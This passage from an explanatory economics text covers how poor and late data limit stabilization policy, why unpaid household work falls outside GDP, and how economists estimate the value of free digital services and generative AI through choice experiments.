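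Even when the link exists, noise and delay limit what officials can do. If each reading of F might be off by 1 in either direction, H could be anywhere from 12.5 to 27.5. If b were only 0.02, the margin of error would grow from 7.5 to 75, making the estimate useless. The calculation also needs two quarters of data and gives the state of the cash sector in the first quarter, so if a shock has hit the sector since then, officials will be responding to outdated conditions.

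Milton Friedman worked out in 1953 how good a response has to be before it does more good than harm. Let σ<sub>X</sub> be the size of the swings in output without any policy, measured by their standard deviation, and σ<sub>Y</sub> the size of the swings that policy adds. Let ρ be the correlation between them. A perfectly informed policy always pushes the opposite way and has a correlation of −1. Policy reduces the variance of output only if

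$$\rho < -\frac{\sigma_Y}{2\sigma_X}$$

A policy strong enough to cancel the swings completely stabilizes the economy only if the correlation between its effects and the swings is more negative than −0.5. A weaker correlation makes the economy less stable than it would be with no policy. Late or noisy figures weaken the correlation, but the accuracy required also depends on how forcefully officials act. At a correlation of −0.5, a full-strength policy leaves the variance unchanged, while a half-strength one cuts it by a quarter. Poor data are therefore a reason for officials to do less, though not necessarily nothing.

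### How good the measurements are

American growth in the third quarter of 2026 illustrates the errors in ordinary GDP figures. BEA first put it at an annualised 3.4 per cent, which is how much output would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. On 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) raised the figure to 4.3 per cent because the agency had revised investment and consumer spending upwards. Before adjustment for inflation, estimated growth rose by only 0.6 points, from 5.6 to 6.2 per cent, so about a third of the revision came from a lower estimate of price rises. The 0.9-point revision was larger than usual, since BEA's first two estimates differ by an average of about half a point, up or down.

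Real gross domestic income grew by 4.4 per cent, which is some evidence that 4.3 is closer to the truth than 3.4. But comparing the two totals doesn't test the price data, because BEA uses the same price index to remove inflation from both.

The revision hardly matters for an interest rate decision. An extra 0.9 percentage points of annualised growth over one quarter makes GDP about 0.2 per cent larger, which raises the interest rate in Taylor's formula by 0.1 percentage points.

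Errors in potential output can be far bigger because they build up over the years. Suppose officials believe that potential output is growing by 4 per cent a year when its growth has slowed to 3 per cent. After five years their estimate is 5 per cent too high. They see a gap of −5 per cent in an economy running at full capacity, and Taylor's formula gives them an interest rate 2.5 percentage points too low.

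Something similar happened in the 1970s, when American productivity growth slowed and economists were late to recognise it. Consumer prices rose by more than 13 per cent in 1979. Taylor later compared interest rates in that period with his rule, using revised data, and found that the Federal Reserve had kept them too low. Athanasios Orphanides, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, thought this test unfair because officials in the 1970s did not have the revised data. In *Activist Stabilization Policy and Inflation* (2000), he ran Taylor's rule on the figures the Commerce Department had published at the time. The results did not differ greatly from the Federal Reserve's actual policy, so officials using the rule would probably have made much the same mistake.

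Orphanides (2001), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, showed that the problem extended beyond one bad decade. A rule for setting interest rates gave considerably different rates with real-time data than with revised data, and economists who studied past policy with revised data misread what officials had been trying to do. Orphanides and Simon van Norden found in 2002 that later revisions to American output gap estimates were about as large as the gaps themselves, so an official who saw a gap of −3 per cent could not be confident that there was any gap.

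Economists disagree about whether bad data caused the inflation of the 1970s. Richard Clarida, Jordi Galí and Mark Gertler estimated in 2000 that before 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates by less than the rise in expected inflation, so inflation-adjusted interest rates fell just as prices accelerated. That would have been a mistake even if the Fed had measured output accurately. But they too used revised data. In *Monetary Policy Rules and the Great Inflation*, Orphanides (2002) used the outlook for inflation and unemployment that policymakers had at the time, and found their decisions essentially indistinguishable from the systematic approach that economists often recommend. His evidence is hard to reconcile with the view that officials were simply careless about inflation. It supports using the output gap more cautiously, and in later work Orphanides has favoured rules based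 on growth rates. The estimated growth rate of potential output is still correct if the estimated level is 5 per cent too high in every quarter.

### The condition of the statistical agencies

Many of the surveys behind these figures have become less reliable since the 2010s because fewer people answer them. Economics Observatory's *Labour market statistics* reports that the response rate for the main American household survey has fallen from over 90 per cent in 2010 to below 70 per cent. The rate for the British equivalent, the Labour Force Survey, fell further, from 47.6 per cent in the summer of 2013 to a low of 14.6 per cent a decade later, according to *The UK’s flagship labour force survey may be getting more reliable* (Thomas, 2026), an article for the payroll company Deel.

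The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which runs the survey, suspended the figures based on it from October 2023 to February 2024, and the figures lost their status as accredited official statistics. ONS then hired more interviewers and raised its payments to households. According to ONS, the response rate in Great Britain was 25.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. The dataset covered about 80,000 people, up from a low of 44,000 in 2023, partly because ONS had approached more households. A bigger sample reduces random error, but not the bias that arises if people who refuse to answer differ from those who agree.

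ONS statisticians have tested for that kind of bias by linking survey answers to payroll tax records. *Building a clearer picture of the labour market by integrating survey and administrative data* (McKeown and Ayoubkhani, 2026) reports that correcting for it would raise the employment rate at the start of 2024 by 0.8 percentage points, or about a third of a million people. Most of them had appeared in the published figures as inactive, meaning neither in work nor looking for it. Economists were then debating why so many Britons had left the workforce after the pandemic, since a smaller workforce would have lowered the country's potential output. Part of the apparent fall may have been due to who answered the survey. The correction makes little difference in 2025, a sign that the repairs are working.

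Users still have to choose between conflicting labour market figures. In October 2026, ONS's *Labour market overview, UK* (2026) showed a slight rise in the survey's employment rate while the number of employees on payrolls fell. The MP Chris Curtis pointed out in *We don't know how many people are unemployed* (2026) that a month later the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6 per cent, while benefit claims rose and payrolls fell by 32,000. Of the eighteen economists who answered CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* in September, half had low or very low confidence in the labour market figures, while three-fifths had high confidence in the consumer price figures.

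ONS has built an online-first replacement survey, which it once expected to introduce in September 2023. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) says that the new survey is still not ready and that the switch will probably come in November 2027, if an assessment that July goes well. Running both surveys at once has strained the office. In May 2026 it assigned too few telephone interviewers to the old one, though this had minimal effect on the headline rates. By April the statistics regulator judged that ONS had fully met only four of its twelve recommendations (OSR, *Update report Labour Force Survey Transformation*, 2026). In November the UK Statistics Authority, which oversees ONS, accepted a parliamentary committee's finding that the office's culture was a significant cause of its failures (UK Parliament, *UK Statistics Authority accepts Committee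 findings in full*, 2026).

American agencies have also had political trouble. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), after the bureau reported weak job growth and cut its estimates for the previous two months. He accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the figures. The Senate confirmed her successor, Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the bureau, by 51 votes to 47 on 7 August 2026. That morning BLS had published its largest downward revisions to job growth since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no evidence of manipulation before or after the dismissal. The article also reports that more than a third of the bureau's senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, and that lack of money had forced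 it to collect fewer consumer prices and drop about 350 producer price indices.

The government shutdown of October and November 2025 left a permanent gap in the data. BLS has no household survey estimates for October, including the unemployment rate, because it did not conduct the survey that month or try to collect the answers later. It also collected no consumer prices by survey that month. Instead, it carried forward September's prices and used April's figures for rents, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*.

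Rents caused the longest distortion, because BLS divides its rent sample into six groups and visits each one every six months. If rents were rising by 0.3 per cent a month, the rent index would show no increase in October 2025, 0.3 per cent a month from November to March, and 0.6 per cent in April 2026, when interviewers returned to the group they had missed. Rents and their equivalent for homeowners make up about a third of the whole price index, so overall prices would look only about 0.1 per cent too low until April. But BLS could not publish an annual inflation rate for October 2026 because it had no index for October 2025, according to *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* (Cameron, 2026). The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates only weeks earlier. BLS also expects the missing data on household spending to affect the weights in its 2027 price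 index.

### Hayek's objection

Some economists would say that none of this is fatal, because steering the economy never depended on GDP alone. Friedrich Hayek supplied the theory in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), arguing that the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among millions of people. A shipper knows which vessels are sailing half empty, and an estate agent knows which flat has just come free. Statisticians have to discard such details to produce totals, so no central office can ever have them. Prices coordinate people's decisions instead. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

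Hayek was arguing against central planning, but his point applies to steering too. Officials can watch bond yields, commodity prices, tax receipts and payroll records, many of which arrive sooner than GDP. Taylor himself thought central bankers should consult futures markets and surveys of expectations. ONS regards payroll tax records as its most reliable measure of the number of employees. During the shutdown, the Federal Reserve cut interest rates on 29 October 2025 without the September employment report, which BLS did not publish until 20 November. Its chair, Jerome Powell, compared setting policy without the data to driving in fog and said the sensible response was to slow down, much as Friedman's formula implies.

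But such signals rarely agree, and nothing in them shows how much weight each deserves. Suppose tax receipts are up by 5 per cent, payrolls are down by 0.4 per cent and share prices are rising. Inflation may have pushed people into higher tax bands, employees may have become self-employed, and the listed companies may earn most of their profits abroad. To decide whether total spending is too high, governments need national accountants to put these figures into common categories, remove the overlaps and check that incomes match expenditure. Payroll and benefit records cannot simply replace surveys either. Payroll records leave out the self-employed, as Economics Observatory points out, and the number of people on benefits changes whenever a government changes the rules for claiming them.

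Even market signals depend partly on official figures. Traders infer expected inflation from bonds whose payments follow the consumer price index, so they are forecasting a number that BLS has yet to publish. Hayek's argument is strong on who should get the tin but much weaker on questions about totals, such as how large a tax cut the economy can absorb, because no shipper or estate agent has any reason to know the answer.

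## Why is unpaid household work left out of GDP?

Unpaid housework is missing from GDP because it falls outside the production boundary, so a better survey would not add it. CIS-Stat's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, a page from the statistics office of the Commonwealth of Independent States, reproduces the rule from the 2008 edition. Goods that households make for themselves count, but services do not, apart from owner-occupied housing and the work of paid domestic staff, so a family adds to GDP by growing tomatoes but not by cooking them. Software and similar products count if a company makes them for its own use, but not if a household does.

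### The official reasons and Pigou's housekeeper

Cooking and cleaning fit the SNA's general definition of production because a family could hire someone to do them. GDP leaves them out for practical reasons. BEA's *Household Production Economic Statistics* cites the lack of market transactions. *Unpaid Household Work*, a September 2026 report by Congress's audit office, GAO, adds that calculating the value takes extra resources. The 2008 SNA also warns that including so many imputed values would make changes in the market economy harder to see. And if housework counted as production, everyone who did it would be classed as self-employed, which would almost eliminate unemployment by definition.

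In the best-known anomaly, described by the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), national income falls when a man marries his housekeeper. If he paid her 20,000 a year and she does the same work unpaid as his wife, GDP falls by 20,000 even though the house is just as clean. *Household Production Levels and Trends* (2012), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, gives the reverse case, in which two neighbours hire each other to do their housework and GDP rises.

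Statisticians use almost the same argument, about neighbours who swap homes, to justify imputing rent to homeowners. But housing is easier to value than housework, because landlords let millions of similar homes at known rents, while an hour of housework can produce results of very different quality.

### Reid, Kuznets and Waring

Kuznets left housework out of his report to the Senate because he had no reliable basis for valuing it, but he thought the omission made his totals a worse guide to the Depression. According to Conversable Economist's *What's the Value of US Household Production* (2017), families were doing work themselves that they had once paid for. So part of the fall in national income came from work moving into the home, though nobody measured how much.

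In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), the American economist Margaret Reid proposed counting a household activity as production if the household could hire someone else to do it. By this test, cooking supper is production but eating it is not. A later version adds that the replacement must leave the family just as well off. Chris Payne of ONS adopted that version in *Recommendations for the effective measurement of unpaid household services*, the guidance he drafted for the SNA revision. The test is hard to apply to care because a nanny can put a child to bed, but the child and parents may not think it is the same service.

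Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand academic and former member of parliament, made the omission a political issue in *If Women Counted* (1988). She described Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who gets up at four in the morning to fetch water and spends the rest of the day on chores. Official statistics treated Tendai as economically inactive, but national income included the pay of Ben, an American serviceman who waited in an underground bunker for an order to fire a nuclear missile. Waring argued that governments overlook people whose work is missing from their figures. Many economists had not considered housework part of their subject. They regarded it as a moral duty that women performed out of love, according to Axios' *"Women's work" could soon be officially measured in government data* (2024).

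The SNA has counted fetching water as the production of a good since 1993, so part of Tendai's day now falls inside the production boundary, but her cooking is still outside it. Waring's argument is strongest where a government moves work into the home. If a council closes a day centre that costs 1 million a year and relatives take over the care, the accounts show lower public spending and no entry for the relatives' hours. But those hours could be recorded in a separate table without changing GDP.

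Defenders of the present rule say that a total used to manage demand should track monetary transactions. Suppose GDP is 1,000 and housework is worth another 200. In a recession GDP falls to 950, and people who have lost their jobs do extra housework worth 10. The extended total falls by only 3.3 per cent, from 1,200 to 1,160, while GDP falls by 5 per cent. The smaller figure may be closer to the change in living standards, and GAO notes that the COVID-19 recession also looks milder with household work included. But a finance minister who wants to replace lost spending needs to know that it has fallen by 50, because the extra housework gives people no money for rent.

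That is a good reason to keep a total based on money, although GDP already includes some things nobody pays for, such as home-grown vegetables and homeowners' imputed rent. It is less convincing when officials estimate potential output, because someone who spends 40 hours a week on housework could take a job if child care became cheaper, and GDP does not record those hours.

### Two ways to value an hour

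Estimates usually start with time diaries. The American Time Use Survey asks people to account for a whole day, and statisticians pick out the activities that pass Reid's test. They then value the household's labour and equipment:

$$\text{household production} = WL + RK$$

L is hours of work, and W is the wage statisticians assign to them. K is the stock of equipment, such as cookers and cars, and R is the value of a year's use of it.

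The choice of W matters most. Replacement cost is what the household would have to pay someone else. Opportunity cost is what its members could have earned in the same time. Take a couple who do 30 hours of housework a week between them:

| | Hours | At a housekeeper's wage (18) | At specialists' wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 10 | 180 | 220 (cook, 22) |
| Cleaning | 8 | 144 | 144 (cleaner, 18) |
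| Child care | 12 | 216 | 240 (childminder, 20) |
| Total | 30 | 540 | 604 |

One of them is a lawyer who earns 60 an hour and does 10 of the hours. The other is a shop assistant who earns 15 and does 20. Opportunity cost values their work at

$$10 \times 60 + 20 \times 15 = 900$$

If they swapped shares, the figure would be 1,350 for the same meals and clean floors. Opportunity cost is useful for studying why couples divide work as they do, but it is an odd measure of output, and it gives no obvious value to a pensioner's work.

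The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) values unpaid household work at a housekeeper's wage. *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts, 1965–2010* (Bridgman, Dugan and colleagues, 2012) calls this estimate a reasonable lower bound. Specialists' wages would probably give too high a value, because a plumber has better tools and more practice than someone fixing their own tap.

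### How much the omission matters in the United States

Using this method, Bridgman and colleagues found that counting household production would have raised GDP by 39 per cent in 1965 and 26 per cent in 2010.

| Billions of dollars | 1965 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 719.1 | 14,660.4 |
| Unpaid services | 222.4 | 2,591.8 |
| Use of cars, appliances and other durable goods | 54.9 | 1,128.3 |
| Use of public roads | 2.6 | 47.2 |
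| Extended GDP | 998.9 | 18,427.7 |

Unpaid work accounts for only part of those percentages. By itself it would have added 31 per cent in 1965 and 18 per cent in 2010. Most of the rest comes from treating durable goods as household equipment that yields a service every year.

The falling share of household production means that some measured GDP growth was work moving from the home into the market. Suppose a parent takes a job that adds 500 a week to GDP and pays a nursery 300 a week for child care. GDP rises by 800, but total production rises by only about 500 because the child was already receiving care. Before adjusting for inflation, American GDP grew by 6.9 per cent a year from 1965 to 2010, while GDP plus household production grew by 6.7 per cent. Over those 45 years, GDP grew 20.4-fold and the combined total grew 18.4-fold. An earlier, inflation-adjusted BEA account also found a gap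 of 0.2 percentage points, with growth of 3.1 per cent without household production and 2.9 per cent with it.

Not all of the gap is work that moved. The share of unpaid services in GDP depends on hours and on pay:

$$\frac{\text{unpaid services}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{\text{hours per adult} \times \text{housekeeper's wage}}{\text{GDP per adult}}$$

Between 1965 and 2010 the ratio fell by 43 per cent, but average hours fell by only 21 per cent, from 27.2 to 21.5 a week. The rest of the decline occurred because housekeepers' pay grew more slowly than output per adult. The fall would have been smaller if statisticians had valued the same hours at the average wage.

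Not every hour cut from housework became an hour of paid work. Women's housework fell from 40 hours a week to 26, while men's rose from 14 to 17. The share of women with jobs rose from 38 to 55 per cent over the same period. Yet Bridgman and colleagues calculate that if women's employment had stayed at its 1965 level, their housework would still have fallen to about 28 hours, because women without jobs cut back even more than women with jobs. Families were buying more appliances, and hiring help had become cheaper relative to average pay.

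Some families gained little by moving from unpaid to paid work. Leeds University Business School's *When unpaid cooking, cleaning and child care get a dollar value* reports that American single parents' earnings rose sharply but the value of their unpaid work fell. When both are counted, these parents were no better off relative to married parents.

The shift has slowed since. Bridgman (2026), in *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, puts household production at 18 per cent of extended GDP in 2003 and 16 per cent in 2024. These percentages look smaller than the older ones because they are shares of the larger total. Household production would have added about 19 per cent to GDP in 2024 (16 ÷ 84). GAO's estimate is similar, at least $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion, or 19.2 to 20.2 per cent of GDP. Bridgman thinks the share has fallen since 2003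 because spending grew on services that households never produced much of, especially health care, and not because families bought services they used to produce at home. Home kitchens still produced 64 per cent of the combined output of households, restaurants and hotels in 2024, against 67 per cent in 2003.

### Why the British figure is so much larger

ONS's *Household Satellite Account, UK*, released on 24 November 2026, values unpaid household services at £1.5 trillion in 2024, or 52 per cent of GDP. The previous edition put them at 61 per cent in 2023. Most of that drop comes from ONS changing its criteria for which purchases count as inputs to housework and revising its figures for earlier years.

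Britons do not do almost three times as much housework as Americans. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) mostly values housework by counting what households produce and multiplying by a market price, such as the number of wash-loads by the price of a wash, or the miles people travel by the cost of a taxi. It then subtracts inputs, including ingredients. All spending on dried rice counts as an ingredient, but only half of spending on fresh fruit does, and the other half counts as final consumption.

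Meals are worth 4 to 5 per cent of GDP in both the British and American accounts, but transport is worth about 16 per cent in the British account and about 3 per cent in the American one. ONS includes people driving, cycling or walking themselves somewhere when this replaces paid transport, while BEA leaves out the use of cars for commuting and leisure because nobody can commute on someone else's behalf. Child care is also measured differently. ONS counts all the hours that a child is not at school, in a nursery or in other formal care, minus any time the child spends alone, while GAO's total leaves out the time that adults spend supervising a child while doing something else.

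A household account is therefore a poor way to compare countries unless both use the same method. It is better for following one country over time. In the previous edition of the British account, including household services made little difference to growth. Before adjusting for inflation, GDP grew by 47 per cent between 2014 and 2023, and by 46 per cent with household services included.

### What SNA 2025 recommends

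SNA 2025 still leaves unpaid household services out of GDP. The United Nations' draft chapter *Measuring well-being* places them in extended accounts. The handbook suggests seven categories: child care, adult care, meals, transport, household management, housework and shopping. Bridgman used all seven in the latest American figures. Payne also recommends parallel accounts in hours, because a money value will not capture everything unpaid work contributes.

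In presenting the guidance, Zwijnenburg and Payne (2024) explain that when a parent minds a child while cooking, the second activity counts as additional output only if the family would normally have to buy it separately. They also say that none of this is compulsory, and that countries with no regular time-use survey can continue without a household account.

### When machines do the housework

For most of the past century, the puzzle was how to measure work that moved from the home to the market, but artificial intelligence could move some of it back. In *Making AI Count*, Coyle and Poquiz (2025) list this shifting boundary between market and home production among the measurement problems AI creates. They also note that recorded output may fall when a chatbot takes over medical triage or speeds up legal work, even if the results are as good or better.

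Suppose a household pays an accountant 300 for a tax return. The next year it does the return itself in two hours, using a chatbot subscription that costs 20. Recorded spending on tax returns falls from 300 to 20. GDP may fall by less, because the household may spend what it saved and the accountant may find other clients. A household account based on hours would value the two hours at a housekeeper's wage of 18 an hour, which adds only 36 and brings the total for this tax return to 56. A British-style account that used the market price of a tax return would still show 300, at least until competition from chatbots pushed the accountant's price down.

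Housework raises a similar problem. The couple above do 8 hours of cleaning a week, worth 144. If a robot cuts that to one hour and a week's use of the robot is worth 25, the value recorded in the account falls to 43, even though the home is just as clean. Coyle and Poquiz write that replacement cost "may no longer be sufficient" once machines do much of the work, and they call for better measures of household capital. Household equipment was growing in importance long before robots. Bridgman and colleagues estimate that durable goods' share of the combined value of unpaid services and durables rose from 20 per cent in 1965 to 30 per cent in 2010.

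The lower figure may be correct. If cleaning firms buy the same robots and cut their prices, cleaning has become cheaper, and its value in money should fall. That fall wouldn't mean that homes are dirtier. Separating changes in price from changes in quantity requires a deflator, and ONS has none readily available for unpaid household services. Counting wash-loads partly avoids this problem because it measures the quantity of laundry directly, whether a person or a robot loads the machine.

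GDP also treats household equipment differently from business equipment. It counts a family's cleaning robot once, as consumption in the year of purchase, but counts a cleaning company's robot as investment, and that robot helps to produce sales every year afterwards. Extended accounts can treat the family's robot as investment too, but they still leave out some equipment. Bridgman excludes personal computers from household capital because people also use them for leisure, so the computer on which the couple did their tax return adds nothing to the measured value of the work.

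ONS counts a trip in a self-driving car as an unpaid transport service because someone has to supervise the car. That reasoning would no longer apply if a car could take a child to school with no adult on board, though the family would still save the taxi fare.

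## How much value do free digital services provide that GDP omits?

Unlike a home-cooked meal, a free search engine comes from a company, and the national accounts record that company's production, but they record nothing for the households that use the search engine.

### How the accounts treat a service nobody pays for

Suppose the bakery in the bread economy still sells 250 worth of bread but now pays a search engine 20 for advertising. The search engine buys nothing from other firms, so its value added is 20, and the bakery's falls from 90 to 70. Advertising is an intermediate input like flour, and its cost is already in the price of the bread. GDP stays at 250, all of it bread, however many searches households run. Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, note that statisticians have long treated commercial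 television the same way. Wikipedia is an exception, because the accounts count as consumption what a non-profit provides to households. In 2011 that came to about $0.2 billion.

If the search engine dropped its advertising and charged households 20 for subscriptions, the same searches would count as final consumption. GDP would rise to 270 if bread still cost the same.

The economists Leonard Nakamura and Rachel Soloveichik have proposed removing this anomaly by treating advertising as barter. Households would supply the service of watching ads and receive entertainment or information in return, valued at what it cost to produce. Applied to newspapers and broadcasters as well as websites, this method would raise American GDP by about 0.5 per cent. It would barely change the growth rate, because advertising is a small and fairly stable share of the economy.

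A free chatbot without advertising leaves even less trace. Take a company that earns 100 from subscribers, pays 150 to rent computers and pays its staff 40. Most of its users pay nothing, and investors cover the loss of 90. The company's value added is 100 − 150 = −50. If the owner of the computers buys nothing from other firms, its value added is 150, so together they add 100 to GDP, which is exactly what the subscribers paid. The income approach gives the same answer:

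$$150 + 40 - 90 = 100$$

The cost of serving the free users has dropped out, because the investors' loss cancels it. If subscribers covered the whole cost by paying 190, GDP would include all 190, but it would appear as the subscribers' consumption. (Money spent on building the model is a separate matter, since the accounts can treat it as investment.)

Most chatbot users pay nothing. Coyle and Poquiz report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users, so about 4 per cent were paying. Statisticians could value the free use at what it costs to provide or at the price of the paid version, but neither figure measures how much users benefit. Advertising revenue doesn't either, because advertisers pay for viewers' attention regardless of how much the viewers enjoy the programme.

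### Paying people to stop

Economists measure that benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what the buyer actually pays. Someone who would pay up to $100 for shoes that cost $70 gains a surplus of $30. When a service is free, the surplus is the full amount the user would have paid for it.

Free services have no market price to show what they are worth to users, so Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered people money to give them up. Each person received one offer, such as $50 to leave Facebook for a month. The sums varied between people, and the share who refused each sum gives a demand curve. In the Facebook experiment, the researchers made the offer real for one participant in every 200 and paid those who accepted after checking that they had stayed off Facebook.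 The median user wanted $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the margins of error overlap.

The team also made real offers to students in a European laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter. To reach a larger sample, they used hypothetical offers and collected about 65,000 answers from American internet users over two years.

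| Service, all providers | Median value of a year's access, 2017 |
|---|---|
| Search engines | $17,530 |
| Email | $8,414 |
| Maps | $3,648 |
| Video | $1,173 |
| Online shopping | $842 |
| Social media | $322 |
| Music | $168 |
| Messaging | $155 |

### From answers to a growth rate

Price indexes normally compare products that were on sale in both periods, so they miss what people gain when a new product appears. In 1940 the British economist John Hicks proposed that statisticians treat a new product as if it had already existed at its reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy it. The drop from that price to the actual price then counts as a fall in prices.

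Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, extend the idea to free products (the B stands for benefits). Their simpler method avoids estimating a reservation price. It adds to GDP the money that users would need to be as well off without the service:

$$\text{GDP-B growth} = \frac{Y_1 + m_1N_1}{Y_0 + m_0N_0} \times \frac{1}{P} - 1$$

Y is GDP in current money, m is the compensation per user, N is the number of users, and P is the rise in prices. 0 and 1 mark the earlier and later years.

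For Facebook, the researchers pooled 2,885 American users from 2016 and 2017. The median value was $42.17 a month, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from $32.53 to $54.47. That makes $506 a year, and 202 million users bring the total to $102 billion. Facebook did not exist in 2003, when GDP was $11.51 trillion, and prices rose by 31 per cent by 2017. The addition to growth is therefore

$$\frac{0.102}{11.51 \times 1.31} = 0.0068$$

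or 0.68 percentage points over 14 years, which is about 0.05 points a year. Official real GDP grew by 1.83 per cent a year over the same period.

The second method does use a reservation price. The researchers drew a straight line through the demand curve and extended it to the point where nobody would keep Facebook, which gave $2,152 a year in 2003 dollars, or about $2,800 in 2017 dollars. The gain to users is the triangle under that line:

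$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (2{,}800 - 506) \times 202 \text{ million} \approx \$231 \text{ billion}$$

This adds 0.11 points a year, twice as much as the first method. The result depends heavily on the reservation price, the point where the line meets the axis. The estimate leaves out the answers to the lowest and highest offers, $1 and $1,000. With those included, the reservation price is $8,126 and growth rises to 2.20 per cent a year. If the reservation price is instead set at twice the median value, a rule of thumb, growth is 1.84 per cent, almost the same as the official figure.

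They also applied the first method to smartphone cameras, with 213 Dutch students bidding for payment in exchange for having their cameras sealed with tape for a month. The median value was €68 a month, close to the one-time price one manufacturer charged to add front and back cameras to a phone. The draft's calculation adds 0.21 percentage points a year to Dutch growth, but its abstract gives 0.63, and a small sample of students is weak evidence for either number.

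### What Americans gain from generative AI

Collis and Brynjolfsson used the same kind of question to estimate that Americans gained $97 billion of consumer surplus from generative AI in 2024. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes their comparison of this figure with the main providers' American revenue of about $7 billion. Collis's slides, *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, show the demand curve behind the estimate.

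| Offer to give up all AI tools for a month | Users who would refuse |
|---|---|
| $1 | 56% |
| $3 | 51% |
| $7 | 47% |
| $20 | 42% |
| $55 | 28% |
| $150 | 28% |
| $400 | 12% |

The average value is the area under this curve, since a person who values the tools at $60 refuses every offer below $60. Joining the points with straight lines gives about $98 a month, and the total is

$$82.3 \text{ million users} \times \$98 \times 12 = \$97 \text{ billion}$$

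About half of the $98 comes from the range between $150 and $400, so a minority of enthusiastic users accounts for much of the total. Just under half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month in return for $3.

Later surveys show the surplus growing rapidly. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) put it at $116 billion in July 2025 and $172 billion in March 2026 (the March survey had 1,908 usable answers). Between the two surveys, the average value per user rose from $98 to $124.50 a month, and the estimated number of users rose from 99 million to 115 million. The newest figure, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion in July 2026. All of the increase since March came from new users, because the average value per user fell slightly.

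A rise of $67 billion in a year is about 0.2 per cent of American GDP, more than either estimate for Facebook. But the Facebook calculation multiplied the number of users by the median value, while the AI calculation uses the mean. Using the median for AI, which was $11.48 a month in March 2026, would give a total of about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The mean is the right number for a total because it includes the people who value the service most, but a few extreme answers can change it a lot. The researchers capped each answer at $500 a month because 12 per cent of users refused even that, so the true mean could be higher.

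The early data are also uncertain. For the end of 2024, Collis reports a sample of 2,000 and a curve with a median just above $3, while the 2026 paper describes a December 2024 survey of 502 people with a median of $0.52. The same paper gives the July 2025 median as $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another.

### How far to trust the answers

The AI offers in the 2025 and 2026 surveys were all hypothetical. Collis reports that real offers for Facebook produced values 3.5 times as high as hypothetical ones, even though people often exaggerate when nothing is at stake. That would explain why Facebook alone is valued at $506 a year in the figures above, but all social media together at only $322. If AI tools resemble Facebook in this respect, $183 billion is too low, but nobody has shown that they do.

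The wording of the choice matters even more. In another part of the 2019 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues showed people lists of losses, including pay cuts, and asked them to pick the best and the worst. They ranked a year without any search engine as worse than earning $500 less but not as bad as earning $1,000 less. When the team offered people money to give up search engines for a year, the median amount they required was $17,530. People's income limits how much they will pay to keep something, but not how much compensation they can demand for losing it. The two methods ranked services similarly, with a correlation of 0.91, so the rankings are far more reliable than the dollar amounts.

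Adding the amounts together creates further problems. A user might give up one search engine for a small payment because others remain, yet demand thousands to give up all of them. People may want a large payment to leave a social network only because their friends are on it, and some may be harmed by the service without recognising it. Some of the value is also already in GDP. Nearly half of the AI users surveyed in 2026 used the tools at work. If a chatbot helps an accountant finish more tax returns, GDP already includes the extra returns, so adding the accountant's full valuation of the chatbot would count part of the benefit twice.

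Proponents of GDP-B reply that estimated changes over time are more reliable than estimated levels, because the same bias affects every survey. This is reasonable for an established service surveyed the same way each year, but less convincing for AI, whose early users may answer differently from the millions who joined later.

### Was consumer surplus ever part of GDP?

Even a perfect valuation would face the objection that GDP has never included consumer surplus for any good or service. If someone would pay 10 for a loaf but gets it for 2.50, the purchase adds only 2.50 to GDP. Byrne and colleagues compare using Facebook to playing football with one's children, where GDP includes the ball but not the enjoyment of the game. Adding the surplus from Facebook but not from bread or antibiotics would make the digital economy look too important. This objection is correct for the total in any one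 year, and the GDP-B team largely accepts it, describing the new measure as a companion to GDP that tracks welfare.

The objection is weaker for growth, because real GDP does reflect part of what consumers gain when prices fall. In the earlier example, the economy spends 100 on bread and buys 10 calculators at 10 each. The next year a phone app replaces the calculators and 30 people use it. If the app costs 0.01 and statisticians treat it as a calculator that has become much cheaper, the Fisher volume index rises by about 42 per cent, even though total spending has halved. If the same app is free and they simply drop calculators from the accounts, measured output falls by 50 per cent, even though the price differs by only 0.01.

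Byrne and colleagues accept that new free products can in principle bias measured growth, but they think most of the benefit belongs outside GDP, because users combine the service with their own time to produce something for themselves, as they do when they cook. Paul Schreyer of the OECD has proposed recording it separately as household production of leisure. The amounts would again depend on the method. An average Facebook user spends about 240 hours a year on the site. Valued at $20 an hour, that time is worth almost $970 billion across all users, compared with $102 billion from the choice experiment.

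### Could free services explain the slowdown after 2004?

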